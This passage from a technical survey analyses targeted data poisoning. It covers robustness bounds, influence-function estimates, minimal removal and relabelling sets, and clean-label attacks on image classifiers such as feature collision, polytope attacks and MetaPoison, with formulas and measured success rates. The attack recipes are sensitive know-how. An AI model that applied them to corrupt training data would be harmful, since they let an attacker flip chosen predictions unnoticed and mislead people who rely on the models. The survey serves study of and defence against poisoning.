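The guarantee assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If an attacker replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, then with probability at least 90% SEVER finds weights at which the gradient of the true average loss has a length at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus an extra term if training stops short of the optimum. This bound does not depend on the number of features. If the loss is half the squared distance to each data point, the optimum is the mean, and the theorem puts the estimate within order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of it. Class B has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so 1% poisoning could still shift its mean by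 about 0.06 and the boundary by about 0.03, ignoring constants. The theorem does not protect targets closer to the boundary than that.

No method can remove this error if we know only the variance. Suppose 1% of the points lie ten standard deviations out. They could be genuine or poisoned. If they are genuine, they move the true mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The sample looks the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least a twentieth of a standard deviation in one of them.

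A limit on how far the weights can move protects some inputs. If a linear classifier scores an input $x$ as $w \cdot x$, and an attacker can move the weights by a distance of at most $r$, the score changes by at most $r\lVert x \rVert$. The attacker therefore cannot change the predicted class of an input whose score is further from zero than this. Applying the rule requires a value for $r$, but the theorem leaves out the constant. Its guarantee for neural networks is even weaker, because it ensures only that no small change to the weights would quickly lower the average loss. Two networks can both meet that condition and still classify the target differently.

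The SEVER experiments also measured average error. On Enron emails with 1% of the training data poisoned, test error was 7.4% with SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% with other outlier filters, compared with 3% without poisons. An attacker who wants to get one email past the classifier does not need to change these averages noticeably.

### A numerical limit on average loss

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) computed limits with explicit constants for particular datasets. Their defender deletes every example too far from the centre of its class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the data and the defence, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones.

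The limit comes from a short argument. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean examples and poisons together, so this total is no higher than it would be for any other fixed weights $\theta$. For those fixed weights, the loss on each poison is at most the highest loss of any point that could pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than the total. The average clean loss is therefore at most

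$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; z),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the clean examples and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that pass the filter. The program looks for the $\theta$ that makes this expression smallest. Two assumptions extend the result to new data: that the average loss is about the same on training and test examples, and that the filter does not delete clean examples that matter.

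With 30% poisons, the limit on the error was 10% for photographs of dogs and fish and 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens. None of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. But on film reviews, 3% poisons raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the reviews have so many irrelevant features that harmful points can easily pass the filter.

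These figures assume that the defender knows the true class centres. If the defender computes them from the poisoned data, the poisons also move the filter. In the example with classes A and B, a filter that deletes B points more than 2 away from the true centre forces the attacker to place poisons at 2 or above, so the attack needs 101 of them. If the filter is centred on the poisoned mean, 51 poisons at 1 are enough, because they pull the centre down to just under 3 and so pass the filter. On the handwritten digits, the same weakness allowed an attack with 30% poisons to raise the error to 40%.

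Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate limits the average loss, and they explicitly leave attacks on individual inputs aside. With their loss function, a loss above one means a wrong label. An average loss of 0.1 over the 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish allows a loss of 180 on one of them, so the certificate does not meaningfully restrict the loss on any single image. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a classifier trained on unfiltered data from the same set of photographs and flipped the predictions for more than half of their targets by altering one training image for each.

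### The effect of one training point on one prediction

Koh and Liang adapted Hampel's influence function to estimate what one training point does to one prediction. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples. If a training example $z$ gains a small additional weight, the loss on a test example $z_t$ changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -\,\nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

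Adding a new example changes the loss on $z_t$ by about $\mathcal{I}/n$, and removing an existing one changes it by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The formula has three factors:

- $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the pull of the training example on each weight. In logistic regression, the pull is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the other label. If the model is 99% sure of an example's label, a copy with the opposite label pulls 99 times as hard as the original.
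- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian measures how strongly the rest of the data resist a change in the weights. Where the data hardly vary, resistance is low and a single example has a large effect. Peinemann and colleagues place their poison in such a direction.
- $\nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)$ is the sensitivity of the target's loss to each weight. A poison that moves weights on which the target's prediction does not depend has no effect on it.

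The formula also gives an estimate of the number of poisons. Let $s$ be the target's score, positive as long as the model gives the right label. Replacing the gradient of the target's loss with the gradient of its score gives the amount by which one additional example $z$ lowers the score:

$$a(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla s(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

If the effects of several poisons simply add up, the attacker does best to repeat the example with the largest effect, and the number needed is about

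$$k \approx \frac{s(\hat\theta)}{\max_z a(z)},$$

the target's margin divided by the largest influence per point. In the example with classes A and B, the margin is the distance from the target to the boundary, which is 0.5, and the influence is the shift of the boundary from one poison.

| Centre of class B | Position of the poisons | Estimated shift per poison | Estimated number | Actual number |
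|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −98 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | −2 | 0.03 | 17 | 21 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.01 | 50 | 101 |
| Median | 2 or below | 0.005 | 100 | 100 |

The estimates for the mean are too low. Each added poison has less effect than the one before, because the class has grown and its mean is already closer to the poisons.

In logistic regression, the estimate also shows how the number depends on the size of the problem. Suppose the model has $d$ weights and no penalty on them, and the attacker adds copies of the target with the wrong label. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the target's correct label. The quantity $p(1-p)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, computed for each training example, averages exactly $d$. For a target that is typical in this respect, each copy lowers the score by about $d/(n(1-p))$, so the number of copies is about

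$$k \approx \frac{n}{d}\,(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 10,000 examples, 100 weights and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives about 22 poisons. The factor $n/d$ is consistent with the rates from learning theory, in which an attacker becomes dangerous once the poisoned share is of order $1/d$. However, the estimate can be far off. For example, a model with a single weight that only learns how common a label is also has $p = 0.9$ when trained on 9,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The formula gives about 2,200 poisons, but the attacker needs 8,000 to make the labels equally common.

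### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers test influence estimates by removing training points, retraining, and comparing the actual change in loss with the estimated change. In a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found a close match for the 500 most influential points. For a neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, although they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. Training only the last layer of a network, as in transfer learning, is much like logistic regression, so the estimates should be most reliable there.

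Influence estimates soon proved less reliable for other networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and kept them small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without one. In another comparison, widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The accuracy of the estimates also varied a great deal between test points, which is a particular problem when there is only one target.

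*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to five sources. The formula describes a small adjustment to the existing weights, whereas retraining starts from random ones. Practitioners add a term to the Hessian to make it invertible, which keeps the new weights close to the old. Training usually stops before the optimum, so retraining also shows the effect of more training. The other two sources are the linear approximation and errors in inverting the Hessian, which were at least ten times smaller than the first three in most networks.

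Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately what happens if one removes a point and adjusts the network while keeping its other predictions much as they were, which differs from retraining without the point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. This estimate is useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but how many poisons will work against a victim who trains from scratch depends on the effect of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI models, still describes the original influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

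The formula covers one point at a time, so its estimates may not hold for attacks with several poisons. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups of points correlated well with the actual effects on real datasets, even where the errors were large. They also showed in theory that this correlation need not hold in general. A good correlation is enough to choose which points to use, but not to estimate how many are needed. If the estimates are twice the true effects, the attacker needs twice as many poisons as estimated.

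The most accurate estimates so far come from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Their method works backward through every training step to compute how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final loss, without assuming that the model's final parameters are an optimum. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97 after removing 1% of the fine-tuning data. The predictions were also close in absolute size, whereas those of earlier methods were not of the right order of magnitude. For one test image, the method takes only three to five times as much computation as training the model, so it is practical for a single target.

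Two features of this test make it easier than predicting an attack. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with the same random starting weights and data order, and an attacker usually knows neither. They also removed images at random, so many of the effects cancelled out. If 500 images each have an effect of the same size in a random direction, the total is typically about 22 times one effect. An attacker chooses 500 poisons that all push the same way, so the total is 500 times one effect. This changes the model much more, and the predictions already became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data.

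Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the method on small language models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps with an 86-million-weight model, the quantity that the method carries back through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting this growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps, with a 152-million-weight model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

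Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the original ones (at most 0.09). Broader patterns carried over, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects. If the same holds for classifiers trained from scratch, an attacker cannot find the best poisons for the victim's model by ranking points in a single run of their own. Researchers searching for the smallest set of training points that flips a prediction also have to retrain the model to confirm that a set works.

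## Computing the smallest change that flips a prediction in a real dataset

Trying every possible set of training points is impractical for all but tiny datasets, so researchers estimate each point's effect on the prediction, pick the set that seems most likely to flip it, and retrain the model to check only that set.

### Removing data from a regression

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) studied conclusions in economics, such as whether a policy raised or lowered incomes. Their method uses influence functions to estimate how much removing each data point would change the result. It then adds up the largest effects in the desired direction until the total is enough to overturn the conclusion.

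One example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars per fortnight, but the standard error was 5.88, so the estimate was not significantly different from zero and its sign was uncertain. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.4 dollars, and removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

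A study of public health insurance in Oregon is a harder test, because most of its results were highly significant. It covered seven health outcomes for roughly 22,000 people. Removing 0.3% to 1.2% of them was enough to reverse the sign of any of the seven effects, and removing just ten people made one effect statistically insignificant. Broderick and colleagues refitted the model after each removal, and 40 of the 42 refits produced the intended change.

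They also derived a rule for when removing a share $\alpha$ of the data can overturn a result. If $\Delta$ is the necessary change in the result and $\sigma$ is its standard error multiplied by the square root of the sample size, the linear approximation gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha,$$

where $T_\alpha$ depends on the distribution of the influences. For $\alpha = 1\%$, it is about 0.027 if they are normally distributed and can never exceed 0.1. The sample size does not appear in the rule. In a sample of a million, an effect of $0.02\sigma$ is 20 standard errors from zero, yet removing 1% of the data could still reverse it. More data of the same kind increases the number of points that someone would have to remove, but not their share.

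### Removing data from a classifier's training set

This method works for any smooth function of a model's weights, including a classifier's score on a target. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, independently developed a similar search for text classifiers. They used logistic regression on five tasks, including film reviews, tweets and student essays, with either word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model, as inputs.

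Results varied widely between tasks. With word counts, the search found a set of removals for 99% of the tweets tested, and retraining confirmed the flip for 91%. For essays with BERT features, the figures were 9% and 8%. The sets averaged between 134 and 569 examples, depending on the task and the features, but some were much smaller. The classifier had labelled one favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review with similar vocabulary would have corrected the error.

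A set of examples whose removal flips the prediction after retraining gives only an upper bound on the smallest such set, just as a successful attack gives only an upper bound. Yang and colleagues showed this by taking the first set they found, updating the model as if its examples were gone, recalculating the influences and looking for a smaller set within it. This reduced the average set from 352 examples to 134 for essays represented as word counts, and from 247 to 151 for film reviews.

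Ranking points by their individual effects can also miss points that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training example. The target's two nearest examples are identical and have the correct label, and the third nearest has a wrong label. Removing either copy changes nothing, so each has an estimated effect of zero, but removing both flips the prediction. A search that fails to find a flip therefore does not show that the prediction is safe.

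In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) extended the search to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained many networks on random halves of the dataset. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula (a datamodel) that predicts a network's margin on that image from the list of images the network was trained on. The margin is positive when the network gives the right label. To flip a prediction, they removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the largest coefficients, retrained several times for each number removed, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They added 20% to that estimate to be safe.

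For about half of 300 test images, removing at most 250 training images (0.5% of the dataset) was enough to flip the prediction. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining without the estimated set confirmed the flip for more than 90% of the 300 images.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried choosing the images by influence functions, by a related gradient method and by distance in feature space. The best of these methods needed more than 600 removals per target to flip a fifth of the targets. An upper bound can therefore be at least 15 times too high because of a poor search, and the datamodel bounds may not be close to the true minimum either.

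### Relabelling instead of removing

Flipping a prediction takes far fewer changes by relabelling training points than by removing them. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images could each be flipped with 35 wrong labels, compared with 250 removals.

In logistic regression, relabelling a training example affects the weights more than removing it does. If the model gives probability $p$ to the example's label, the example pulls on the weights with strength $1-p$, and removing it takes that pull away. Relabelling it also adds a pull of strength $p$ in the opposite direction, so the total change is always 1. If the model is 90% sure of the label, relabelling the example has ten times the effect of removing it, to a first approximation. The model fits most training examples confidently, so removing them has little effect.

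Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the influence search to relabelling. They again used logistic regression, on four text datasets and a set of loan records. Their abstract claims that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but their results do not support "always". The search found a set of training points to relabel for 61% of the loan records and for all or nearly all of the film reviews, tweets and hate-speech posts. After retraining, the share of test points whose predictions flipped ranged from 39% for essays with BERT features to 87% for hate speech with word counts. The sets were small for many test points, but the method often underestimated how many labels it had to change.

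In one experiment, researchers deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 posts in the hate-speech data. A classifier trained on the result flagged a harmless sentence about heroism as hate speech. Correcting one of the 1,000 labels would have fixed the error, even with the other 999 still wrong.

Yang and colleagues also found that as they mislabelled more of the training set, up to half of it, flipping a prediction took fewer further relabellings on average. Test accuracy barely changed until about 30% of the labels were wrong, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice that individual predictions had become easier to change.

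### Upper and lower bounds for linear classifiers

These searches all assume that the attacker knows how the victim trains. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* drops this assumption and instead counts the fewest label changes needed for some linear classifier to fit every training label and also give the target the adversarial label. For one test image of a handwritten 0, the paper's tool found that relabelling two of the 1,404 training images from 0 to 4 was enough.

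Finding the exact minimum number of relabellings that flips a prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end, which is already known to be this hard. It turns each point and each link into a training example, so that the fewest relabellings correspond to the fewest chosen points. Any fast method for finding the minimum number of relabellings would therefore solve the network problem too.

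The study computes bounds on the number instead:

- For the upper bound, it adds more copies of the target, with the adversarial label, than there are training examples, and trains a classifier on the result. If that classifier gives the target the adversarial label, the number of original training examples it gets wrong is an upper bound, because relabelling exactly those examples makes it fit the whole dataset.
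- For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, solves the problem exactly for each part, and adds up the answers. This is valid because any relabelling that works for the whole dataset also works within each part.

A linear classifier can usually fit any labels when there are fewer examples than features, so small parts often need no relabelling at all. On four of the 15 datasets, all with at least 300 features, the average lower bound was zero to two decimal places. The gap between the bounds is wide on other datasets too:

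| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Targets with the adversarial label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 and 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Letters (D and O) | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 | 55% |
| Film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 1 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan records | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

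The last column shows that an attack on a real victim may need more poisons than the upper bound. After the relabelling, some linear classifier fits the data and errs on the target, but many others may fit just as well, and training may produce one of those instead. On the digits data, retraining gave the adversarial label for only 17% of targets. The example of the two digits therefore proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that the attack would succeed.

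The lower bound does not hold for real classifiers either, because they do not have to fit every label. If even the best linear classifier gets 500 clean examples wrong, the count is at least 500 for every target, although relabelling a single example might flip the prediction for a target near the boundary. On the film reviews with word features, the influence search of Yang, Xu and Yu needed only 67 relabellings on average, against an upper bound of 1,758. Retraining gave the adversarial label for 61% of the targets.

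### What removal counts say about insertion

Outsiders can usually only insert examples, but the number of removals needed to flip a prediction is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of insertions needed. If the five-neighbour classifier's target is in a region with 1,000 correct examples and nothing else nearby, flipping the prediction takes 998 removals, because three of the five nearest neighbours have to come from elsewhere. Inserting three mislabelled copies of the target also flips it.

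Removing a point can also have more effect than adding one. In the Mexican trial, one household with an extreme profit determined the sign of the estimate. An attacker who could only add households with ordinary profits would need many of them to match the effect of removing that one.

Relabelling counts are a better guide to how many insertions are needed when the attacker can use false labels. In logistic regression, if the model is 90% sure of an example's label, inserting a mislabelled copy has 90% of the effect of relabelling the original. Relabelling 35 such examples therefore has about the same effect as inserting 39 mislabelled copies, as long as the linear approximation holds. Neither count is much use for clean-label attacks, which depend on how close correctly labelled examples can get to the target.

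### Adding poisons to reach a chosen model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) studies insertion directly. The attacker first chooses a complete set of weights $\theta_p$ that would achieve their goal, then adds poisons until training produces a model close to it. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the current data and adds the point on which that model's loss exceeds the loss of $\theta_p$ by the most.

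They also proved a lower bound on the number of poisons. Let $L$ be the total loss on the clean data and $\ell$ the loss on one point. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, which the full theorem includes, the number of poisons $m$ must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{L(\theta_p) - L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\,\bigl[\ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta_p; x,y)\bigr]}$$

for every other set of weights $\theta$ for which the denominator is positive. Training produces $\theta_p$ only if no other weights have a lower total loss. The numerator is the disadvantage of $\theta_p$ on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poison can do to make up for it. If the disadvantage is 300 and each poison can make up at most 2, the attacker needs at least 150 poisons.

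For support vector machines, the lower bound was fairly close to the number of poisons the attack used. On 15,682 census records, Suya and colleagues chose models that would label a whole group of low-income people as high-income. For one group, the attack used 1,866 poisons, and the lower bound for the model it produced was 1,667. For the other two groups, the attack used about 15% more poisons than the bound. The gap was larger for models with a high overall error. On the photographs of dogs and fish, a model with about 10% error took 32 poisons, and the lower bound was 15.

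Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) approach the same problem through gradients. Training a convex model ends where the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so a set of weights is *reachable* with a given budget if some choice of poisons makes the pulls cancel there. For logistic regression with score $w \cdot x$ and no penalty on the weights, the condition is easy to derive. Let $\bar g(w)$ be the average gradient of the loss on the $n$ clean examples. The poisons must cancel $n\,\bar g(w)$, including its component along $w$. If a poison's score in favour of its own label is $t$, it contributes $t/(1+e^t)$ towards cancelling $n\,w \cdot \bar g(w)$. This is never more than about 0.278, however extreme the poison, so

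$$\frac{m}{n} \ge \frac{w \cdot \bar g(w)}{0.278}.$$

If the attacker can choose any feature values, the condition is also sufficient, and $m$ copies of one suitable point will do.

Both bounds concern one particular model, but an attacker who wants to change one prediction can use any model that gets the target wrong. Suppose there are 200 clean examples with a single feature, half at 1 and half at −1, and the label matches the sign of the feature in 180 of them. The trained weight is about 2.2. The target has a feature value of 1 and its correct label is positive, so any negative weight mislabels it. By the reachability condition, a weight of −1 takes 454 poisons, a weight of −0.1 takes 31, and a weight of −0.001 takes only one, a positive example with a feature value of about −175. With a weight of −0.001, the classifier still mislabels the target, although it gives the wrong label a probability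 only just above 50%.

In this example, the attacker's best choice depends on the limits on feature values. If these values must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker cannot use the one extreme poison and needs 161 mislabelled examples to make the weight negative. The formula of Suya and colleagues accounts for such limits because its maximum runs only over points that the attacker may add. It gives exactly 161 when comparing the weight of −0.001 with a weight of zero.

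A lower bound for one prediction would be the smallest of these bounds over all models that misclassify the target. The bound for any one of those models can be large even when the target is easy to flip. On the dog and fish photographs, producing the model with 10% error required at least 15 poisons, but altering a single image was enough to flip most of Koh and Liang's individual targets.

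## Attack experiments on image classifiers

Calculating the smallest number of poisons that would flip a given prediction is impractical for a large neural network, so the evidence comes from attack experiments. Researchers developed the basic clean-label methods between 2017 and 2021, mostly on small photographs.

An attacker who could use false labels would often need only one poison, the target itself with the adversarial label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew* that large networks can fit arbitrary labels, so a victim who trains until the network fits all its data will also teach it this wrong label. The attack might fail if the victim stops training early or if the data include many correctly labelled near-copies of the target.

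Anyone who checks the labels will notice a picture of a bird labelled "dog", so clean-label attacks use correctly labelled images instead.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $b$, which is an ordinary image of the class that the adversarial label names. If the target is a fish and the adversarial label is "dog", the base image shows a dog. They then look for the poison

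$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the position of the image $x$ in feature space. The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the target. The second is small when the poison looks like the base image, so that a human labeller would still call it a dog. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The program repeatedly changes the pixels to bring the poison's features closer to the target's, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base image.

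Before retraining, the network would classify this poison as a fish. The victim trains on it with the label "dog", which moves the boundary in feature space until the poison is on the dog side. The target is at almost the same point, so it usually ends up on that side too.

In their transfer-learning test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, to tell dogs from fish. The training set contained 900 images of each animal and one poisoned image. They repeated the test for 1,099 targets, with a new poisoned image for each, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%.

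Koh and Liang had succeeded with 57% of targets on the same task, using influence functions to choose the pixel changes. They let each colour value change by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Feature collision still had a success rate of 100% under that limit, so larger pixel changes do not explain the difference.

Shafahi and colleagues caution that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. In their experiment, the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, but there were only 1,801 training examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, some choice of weights fits every label, so the victim model was certain to learn the poison's label. The attack also succeeded on all 100 targets when they added a third class, cats, but the weights then outnumbered the examples by more than two to one. With far more examples than weights, the last layer may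 not be able to fit them all, and the poison could be one it fails to fit. One poison was therefore enough for a small retraining set, but the experiment does not show how many a large one would require.

### Why retraining every layer makes the attack harder

Many victims fine-tune a pretrained network, retraining all its layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested a single poison image against fine-tuning on a small CIFAR-10 network, and the attack failed. In one example, the poison was an image of a frog with the same features as a target airplane. Fine-tuning moved the frog back among the other frogs in feature space and left the airplane among the airplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer barely moved, whereas it rotated by 23 degrees on average in the transfer-learning test.

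The poison has the target's features only because the early layers respond too strongly to a few faint pixel changes. If those layers are frozen, the network can fit the poison's label only by moving the decision boundary. If the victim trains those layers too, they can stop responding to the changes, so the poison gets the features of an ordinary frog and the boundary can stay where it is.

Shafahi and colleagues got around this by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image, typically 30% target and 70% base. This gives the poison some of the target's visible features, which training cannot remove as easily. They also made each poison from a different base image. To separate the target from 50 such poisons, the network would need features that distinguish the target from all of them. In the successful attacks, fine-tuning instead moved the target into the poisons' class in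 feature space.

With 50 poisons in a training set of 50,000 images, the network classified about 60% of target birds as dogs. It classified target airplanes as frogs 53% of the time, or 70% when the attacker chose the airplanes that the clean network was least confident about. The attack failed if the overlay, the variety of base images or the optimisation was left out. At 30% opacity, the overlay is hard to notice only for some targets, so some poisons may not meet the clean-label rule.

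### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network. A poison that coincides with the target in the feature space of the attacker's copy may be some distance from it in another network's feature space. A linear boundary can then separate the two, even if the poison is the training example closest to the target.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, place several poisons around the target. A linear classifier scores a weighted average of points as the weighted average of their scores, so if it puts all the poisons in one class, it also puts every weighted average of them in that class. These weighted averages form a convex polytope, a solid shape with the poisons at its corners. Any linear classifier that fits the poisons therefore gives their label to a target inside the polytope, however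 far away the poisons are.

The attacker does not have the victim's network, so the attack uses $m$ stand-in networks with feature maps $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ and looks for $k$ poisons that surround the target in all of them:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_{ij}\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert \phi_i(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j) \bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_i(x_t) \rVert^2}, \qquad c_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} c_{ij} = 1.$$

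The weights $c_{ij}$ define one point of the polytope in network $i$, and the numerator is the squared distance from that point to the target. Each poison must also stay within the pixel limit of its base image. While crafting the poisons, the program randomly switches off some units of the stand-in networks, which has much the same effect as using many more networks.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make image classifiers label 50 images of frogs as ships. They inserted five poisoned ship images into a retraining set of 500 (1%). Each pixel could change by at most 0.1, or about 25 on a 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the success rate was close to or above 50% for most networks, including some whose architecture the attacker had not used. The success rate of feature collision never exceeded 50% against the same networks.

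When the victim retrained all the layers, the attack almost never worked at first. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the features of several layers at once, and the success rate rose above 60% for every architecture among the stand-ins. The rate remained very low for GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed most from the stand-ins'.

The formula gives the attacker no reason to move the target further in once it is just inside the polytope. A small difference between the stand-in networks and the victim's can then put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix this by giving all the poisons equal weight, so that the target has to be near the centre:

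$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert \phi_i(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi_i(p_j) \bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_i(x_t) \rVert^2}.$$

The program is also much faster because it no longer has to search for the weights. Crafting ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603. The best versions of the attack raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points when the victim retrained only the last layer and by about 27 when the victim retrained every layer.

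Aghakhani and colleagues also varied the number of poisons. When only the last layer was retrained, on 500 images, their attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons, 43% with five, 58% with ten and 75% with 25. The results for three, five and ten poisons come from a shortened search of 800 rounds instead of 4,000. In the same shortened search, the original polytope attack succeeded 37% of the time with five poisons.

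Most failures occurred because the retraining set contained genuine frogs close to the target. Additional poisons were more likely to outnumber these frogs, although they did not surround the target any more closely. The five-neighbour classifier is also vulnerable because poisons can outnumber the genuine images near the target. The victim in these experiments had only 50 images per class, so there were few frogs to outnumber. Larger pixel changes helped little. With five poisons, raising the pixel limit from 0.05 to 0.3 only increased the success rate from 40% to 43%.

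The attack can also work for several views of one object. Aghakhani and colleagues crafted five poisons from five photographs of a car taken at different angles, and the retrained networks misclassified about half of the other photographs of the car. Poisons crafted from a single photograph succeeded about 16 percentage points less often. This matters to an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify an object but can't control the angle.

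Both polytope attacks rely on the attacker knowing a good deal about the victim's network. The success rate was only 20–25% when the attacker's stand-in networks and the victim's network had no pretraining images in common. In a standard test, bullseye polytope used 25 poisons among 2,500 images, with a pixel limit of 8, and the attacker had only one network. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used that same network, 10% when the victim's network had the same architecture but different weights, and 6–9% when it had another architecture.

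### Looking ahead through training

None of these attacks takes account of how training will change the network, so they are poorly suited to victims who train from scratch. *MetaPoison* returns to the original problem on two levels, in which the attacker chooses the poisons by their effect on the trained weights. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, make the problem manageable by following the training for only two steps:

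$$w_1 = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_w\, \ell(D_P; w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \alpha \nabla_w\, \ell(D_P; w_1),$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta\, \nabla_P\, \ell\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}); w_2\big).$$

The first line is ordinary training on the poisoned data, with step size $\alpha$. The second changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that would make the network more likely to give the target the adversarial label two steps later. The program computes this direction by differentiating back through both training steps.

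Following more of the roughly 100,000 steps in a complete training run does not necessarily help, because numerical errors accumulate and the poisons become too specialised to one network's path through training. The attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the data, so the poisons have to work for many paths. Huang and colleagues therefore craft them on 24 networks at different stages of training, and restart each network from new random weights when its training ends.

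They limited the change to each pixel value to 8 and also allowed a slight shift in colours. In a fine-tuning test modelled on that of Shafahi and colleagues, without the colour shift, the attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images (0.05%). It needed no overlay. The poisons were not close to the target in feature space, so a defence that looks for poisons near the target could miss them.

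Huang and colleagues tested poisoning on networks trained from scratch. They poisoned images of dogs to make the networks classify a target bird as a dog, and images of frogs to make them classify a target airplane as a frog. They tried ten targets for each pair of classes and trained six networks on each set of poisons. With 500 poisons, 1% of CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the architecture and the classes. It fell most steeply when the number of poisons was reduced from 500 to 50, but some attacks succeeded with five, and occasionally with one. Feature collision never succeeded in this test.

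These victim models were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping and flipping training images. In a separate test, augmentation lowered the attack's success rate only moderately.

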